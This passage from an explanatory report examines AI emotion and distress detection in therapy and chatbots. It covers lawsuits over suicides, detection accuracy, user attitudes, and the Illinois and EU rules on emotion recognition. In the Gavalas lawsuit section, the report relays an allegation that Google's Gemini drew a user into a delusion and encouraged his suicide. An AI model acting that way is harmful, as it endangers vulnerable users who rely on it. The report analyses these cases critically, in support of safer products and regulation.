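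If these allegations are accurate, the software detected the distress and recorded that it was growing, but no effective response followed. The complaint also describes one clear misreading, in which OpenAI's moderation tool rated the self-harm risk of Raine's last photograph at 0%, although the photograph showed preparations for his suicide. The tool apparently assessed the picture without the months of conversation that would have explained it.

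OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Most safety tests score one reply at a time, so each of those referrals would count as a correct response.

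*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) describes another lawsuit, brought after Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. He often spoke aloud to Google's Gemini through Gemini Live, which is designed to detect and respond to emotion in a user's voice. His father alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusion and encouraged his death. According to the complaint, his messages about self-harm and violence produced 38 internal flags, and Google never intervened. Google says that the conversations were part of a fantasy role-play and that Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The flags concerned what he said, so we can't tell from the case whether Gemini misread how he sounded. But the case suggests that a product designed to detect emotion can still fail to respond to it sensibly.

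Lawsuits are a biased sample because they rely on chat logs, which show distress only if the person put it into words. If someone typed "I'm fine" while crying, the logs would contain no evidence of their distress. This may partly explain why perception failures seem rare, although the voice systems that detected a caller crying and still ended the emergency call suggest that failures of response are common as well.

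In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a deliberately hard set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77%. This score measures the quality of responses, but OpenAI didn't report how many distressed users its detection misses. The clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is somewhat uncertain which responses should count as desired.

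### Compared with no help

The main argument for accepting these errors is that most people who need help have no therapist. Frances cites a World Health Organization estimate that a billion people need mental health care and one million clinicians are there to provide it, or a thousand people per clinician. For someone with no therapist, the detector in the example finds 40 distressed turns that would otherwise go unnoticed.

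This is a strong argument for offering people automated help, and trials suggest that text chatbots do help some of them. The case for adding a camera is weaker, because the alternative to a chatbot that reads faces is usually the same chatbot without that feature. To justify reading faces, a developer would have to show that the benefit of detecting more distress outweighs the harm of more false alarms.

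Bad help can also be worse than none. *Can AI be your therapist?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Ruishan Liu, describes a study in which 100 mental health professionals rated chatbots' replies to real patients' questions. The replies often scored well for empathy, but some that seemed empathetic and helpful also overgeneralised or gave advice that crossed clinical boundaries. Frances thinks that people with severe mental illness or chronic social isolation, among others, should not use chatbot therapists until the products are much safer, but some of these people are also the least likely to have anyone else to turn to.

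### Asking, admitting doubt and handing over

The simplest safeguard is to ask the client what she felt. A system could say, "You went quiet when you mentioned your father. What was that like?" This describes something she did and lets her name the feeling, so the system doesn't risk telling her the wrong one.

Asking also improves the numbers. In the example with 50 distressed turns, suppose the therapist follows every alarm with a question. Say that 80% of the distressed clients confirm that something is wrong, and that 10% of the others give an answer that wrongly suggests it. That leaves 32 correct alarms and about 10 false ones:

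$$\frac{32}{32 + 9.5} \approx 77\%$$

However, eight distressed clients deny their distress when asked, so total misses rise from 10 to 18 if the therapist takes them at their word. She should probably treat a denial as a reason to stay attentive and perhaps ask again later. When only 5 turns in 10,000 show severe distress, asking raises the share of alarms that are correct from 0.4% to just 3%.

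Telling a therapist that a client "may be sad" is useful only if the therapist knows whether "may" means 70% or 7%. The right figure depends on both the model and how common sadness is among the therapist's clients, so a developer would have to check the stated probabilities against similar cases. For models tested on generated faces, the raw probabilities were a poor guide to how strong an emotion was, so a tool shouldn't simply display them.

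When no therapist is involved, a chatbot's last resort is to hand the conversation to another model or a person. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which follows safety rules more consistently. Its plans that year also included one-click messages to a trusted contact and possibly a network of licensed professionals reachable through ChatGPT. Only the network would need clinicians on duty.

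An automatic handover depends on the detector, so a person whose distress it misses won't be handed over. Users therefore need a way to reach a human that doesn't depend on an alarm. Handovers would also be difficult to staff. At the rate in the table's last row, a million messages would produce about 100,000 alarms, of which 400 would be correct, and staff would have to read every alarm quickly enough to help.

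## What therapists and clients want, and what the law allows

Some therapists and clients say they would welcome software that reads emotions during a session. But Illinois forbids most therapists to use it, and the European Union allows it under conditions that depend heavily on where the session takes place.

### What students and therapists in China said

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *When and How to Integrate Multimodal Large Language Models in College Psychotherapy*, asked people in China how they would want to use such models in campus counselling. In spring 2024 they held online focus groups with 15 campus therapists. In June they interviewed 20 students, 15 of whom had mental health problems of varying severity. They then surveyed 366 students who had used campus counselling, and asked how willing they would be to use a model at different points, on a scale from 1 to 5:

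| Use of the model | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Gathering information before counselling | 4.1 |
| Helping the therapist during sessions | 4.0 |
| Feedback and evaluation afterwards | 4.2 |
| Everyday counselling without a therapist | 3.9 |
| Full therapy without a therapist | 3.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer the model as a therapist's assistant and distrust it as a therapist. The interviews support this, since only half of the students were positive about independent AI therapy and several opposed it outright. The survey supports it much less, because the average rating for independent therapy is well above the midpoint of the scale and only 0.2 points below the average for helping a therapist during sessions.

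Some of the people interviewed also wanted emotion recognition. Half of the students wanted the model to monitor sessions and make suggestions, and some of them mentioned faces and voices. One said he would trust it only if it gave accurate, real-time feedback on the emotions in a person's speech and expressions. A junior therapist wanted it to record gestures, tone and facial expressions. Yet the students' most common worry was that a model would not perceive or understand emotions well enough.

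The researchers may have encouraged some of this interest by playing a video before each interview that gave emotion perception as an example of what the models can do. All the interviewees had already used such models, so they were probably more favourable than the average client. The survey asked about stages of counselling, not emotion recognition, so it can't show how many students want that feature.

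In the interviews, the students with the most severe problems were the most willing to let a model gather information before a session, but the least willing to let it take part in the session itself. Each group had only five students, but in the survey, too, students with more severe anxiety were 0.27 points less willing to accept a model during sessions than students with borderline anxiety. Live emotion reading would happen during the session, so the clients with the most distress to detect may be the most likely to refuse it.

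Most of the junior therapists saw a use for the models during sessions, but fewer of their senior colleagues did. One senior therapist, though, thought help with assessing crises would relieve a lot of pressure.

About half of the therapists worried about confidentiality, and many students did too. But in the survey, students with stronger privacy concerns were slightly more willing to accept therapy from an AI alone. Perhaps some of them care more about keeping their problems from other people than from a company's servers. The result also suggests that the worries people mention don't reliably predict what they will accept.

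#### What stated preferences can show

Interviews like these are useful for finding objections that a developer hadn't thought of. One therapist asked what would happen if a client transferred feelings about a parent onto the model, a concern that a benchmark would not reveal.

The interviews are much less useful for predicting behaviour, because the researchers asked for opinions and did not test an emotion reader in anyone's counselling. A student who likes the idea in an interview might stiffen when a camera is scoring her face, or stop noticing it after ten minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that people in other countries may feel differently. The interviews are also more than two years old, and opinions about AI may have changed since.

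Clients can judge whether they feel comfortable with a camera, but they cannot know how often the software would be wrong about them, so even if everyone wanted the feature, that would not show that it works.

### The Illinois ban

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states," whatever a therapist might prefer. They also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved. The bill became law on 1 August 2025 and took effect immediately, according to the legislative record, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025).

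The item on treatment plans has an exception for plans that the therapist reviews, but the item on emotions has none, so neither supervision nor the client's agreement makes emotion detection legal. Elsewhere in the Act, a therapist who wants AI to write notes from a recorded session must tell the client in writing and get the client's explicit consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count as consent.

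The wording doesn't limit the ban to faces and voices, so it seems to also cover programs that label the emotions in a transcript. But the Act also lets therapists use AI to analyse anonymised data "to track client progress or identify trends," provided they review the results. Tracking a depressed client's progress seems to require detecting a mental state, and the Act doesn't resolve this conflict. It could therefore either allow or ban software that predicts deterioration from questionnaire scores, which has a much better record than software that reads faces.

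The Act's definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, among others, but leaves out physicians, including psychiatrists. A psychiatrist could therefore apparently use a tool that is illegal for a psychologist. However, the Act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. Read literally, that would stop psychiatrists from doing so, which the legislature can't have intended. A psychiatrist who relied on the definition would be taking a risk.

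Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Each violation can cost up to $10,000, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act permits most emotion recognition but regulates it. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes the face and voice.

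The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission reads that definition. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, so details could still change. The draft expresses serious concerns about the science behind these systems, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used the same terms for three of their four tests of whether a scowl reveals anger.

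The draft and the European Commission's *Biometrics* page give the same examples of what the definition covers:

| System | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Call-centre software that judges from a customer's voice whether she is angry | Yes |
| A watch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate | Yes, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| A camera that detects that a driver is falling asleep | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
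| A device that counts how often a newsreader smiles | No, because it only observes an expression |

The last example matters for therapy. Software that reports "she spoke more quietly after you mentioned her father" only describes behaviour, while software that reports "she is sad" infers an emotion. But the exemption does not apply if the software uses the quiet voice to infer sadness, even if it displays only the description. The law is less clear about software that only measures loudness and leaves the inference to the therapist, but this seems to fall outside the definition. It would also spare the therapist a possibly wrong label.

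Words alone are generally not biometric data, so software that finds emotion only in a transcript appears to fall outside these rules. The way someone types can be biometric, so a chatbot that inferred stress from keystrokes might be covered. A developer could avoid most of the regulation by leaving out the camera and the microphone. This might not make estimates of symptoms much less accurate, because the transcript was the most useful single source in the Trier sessions.

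#### The ban at work and in education

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

The ban protects therapists, who are at work, but not ordinary clients, who are neither at work nor at school. A clinic could therefore break the law by rating how tense or irritated its therapists sounded, even though it could legally rate clients from the same recordings. This could easily happen by accident, because software that analyses a conversation has to separate the two voices before it can exclude the therapist's.

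Campus counselling is a harder case. The students in Wang and colleagues' study wanted emotion recognition in a university, one of the two settings where the EU ban applies. A counselling service would have to argue that its purpose was medical, which might work for treating diagnosed depression but would be much less convincing for a student who wants to talk about exam stress. Under the Commission's separate guidelines on banned practices, from February 2025, the medical exception is narrow and doesn't cover monitoring general well-being.

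#### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

Outside those two settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Developers will have to meet several requirements, including ones on training data, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. These were due to apply in 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it amended the Act in July.

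| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on emotion recognition had little force for its first eighteen months because, according to a European Commission report, the rules for enforcing it applied only from 2 August 2026. The amendment didn't change the ban or the duty to inform.

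It also contains a large exemption for older products. A system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives developers a good reason to launch early. It may not last long if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since developers now replace it every few months.

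Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which already applies, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it, at the latest when the exposure begins. *AI Transparency*, a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the rule covers software that analyses a recording afterwards, and that a spoken announcement can be enough. Data protection law, which applies separately, determines whether the client must also consent.

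The notice may also affect the readings. A client who knows that software is scoring her face has a reason to control her expression, especially if she was already hiding something.

### Medical claims and company policies

In the United States, a product's legal status depends heavily on what its maker claims. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines software intended to diagnose or treat a disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates, but excludes software that is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that "helps you notice your moods" and one that "detects worsening depression" could run the same model on the same voice, but only the second would clearly be a device. This gives companies an incentive to describe their products vaguely, which makes it harder for a clinic to find out what they have tested.

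AI companies also set conditions for customers who build products on their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 closely matched the European ban. They prohibited inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, in Europe and elsewhere, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. That clause would not have stopped a developer from building an emotion reader for a private therapy practice.

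### A live distress score for a therapist

Suppose a psychologist in private practice sees clients by video, and software shows her a distress score from 1 to 5 that changes as the client talks.

In Illinois she can't use it, because distress is a mental state on any ordinary reading. She could still use AI to schedule appointments and, with written consent, to draft notes from the recording. But ordinary language models add remarks such as "client appeared anxious" without being asked, and she would have to make sure the software didn't add them, since they could count as detecting an emotion.

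In the EU, the therapist can use the software if she tells the client before the first scored session. The developer could not avoid the rules by renaming the score, because the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly enough to include, for example, an angry attitude. A product launched from December 2027 onward would have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the software is also a medical device, the developer would follow the medical device assessment procedure, which would also cover the AI requirements.

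Human oversight would be the hardest of those requirements to meet in substance. The psychologist can overrule a wrong score only if she has some idea when to expect one, and the published tests on role-played sessions don't report how often models underestimate distress in the most distressed clients. A developer would need to measure that itself.

If she moved from Illinois to a state without such a law, she could use it as long as she followed privacy and professional rules. The main federal question would be whether the developer's claims made it a medical device.

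### A voice chatbot that adjusts to the user's tone

Now suppose a company sells a voice companion that slows down and speaks more gently when the user sounds upset. No therapist is involved.

The Illinois ban on detecting emotions applies only to licensed professionals, so it doesn't cover this company. The company can't legally offer therapy, but it could describe the product as a companion or a self-help tool. But the Act defines therapy to include services provided to "improve an individual's mental health", and a regulator could decide that a chatbot which comforts people every evening does that. If the regulator accepts the company's description, the law would let a lonely person use a program that detects distress with nobody there to notice its mistakes, while barring a trained psychologist from using it.

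The Act removes emotion detection from the setting where someone is best placed to correct its mistakes, but there are reasonable arguments for the law. Its stated aim is to make sure that qualified people deliver therapy, and a legislature can regulate the people it licenses more easily than every app that uses a microphone. Clients could also trust a score more than they should because their therapist uses it.

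In the EU, the first issue is whether the chatbot infers emotions at all. A speech-to-speech model can soften its voice without generating a label such as "sad". But the legal definition depends on the system's purpose, which is fairly clear when a company advertises a companion that "hears how you feel". The case for covering a general voice assistant that happens to pick up tone is weaker. The Commission's draft says only that companions which read emotion from voice or video calls might be high-risk in certain cases. The list of covered systems does include a close comparison, the mood-tracking watch.

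If the chatbot is covered, the company must tell users that the chatbot reads their emotions and, unless this is obvious, that they are talking to an AI. The EU's AI Office would supervise a company that built both the chatbot and the model behind it, as Google did with Gemini Live. A national authority would generally supervise a start-up that uses someone else's model.

Whether the ban applies can depend as much on who buys the technology as on the technology itself. If an employer bought this companion for its staff as part of a well-being programme, the companion would be inferring emotions in the workplace, and the ban would probably apply.
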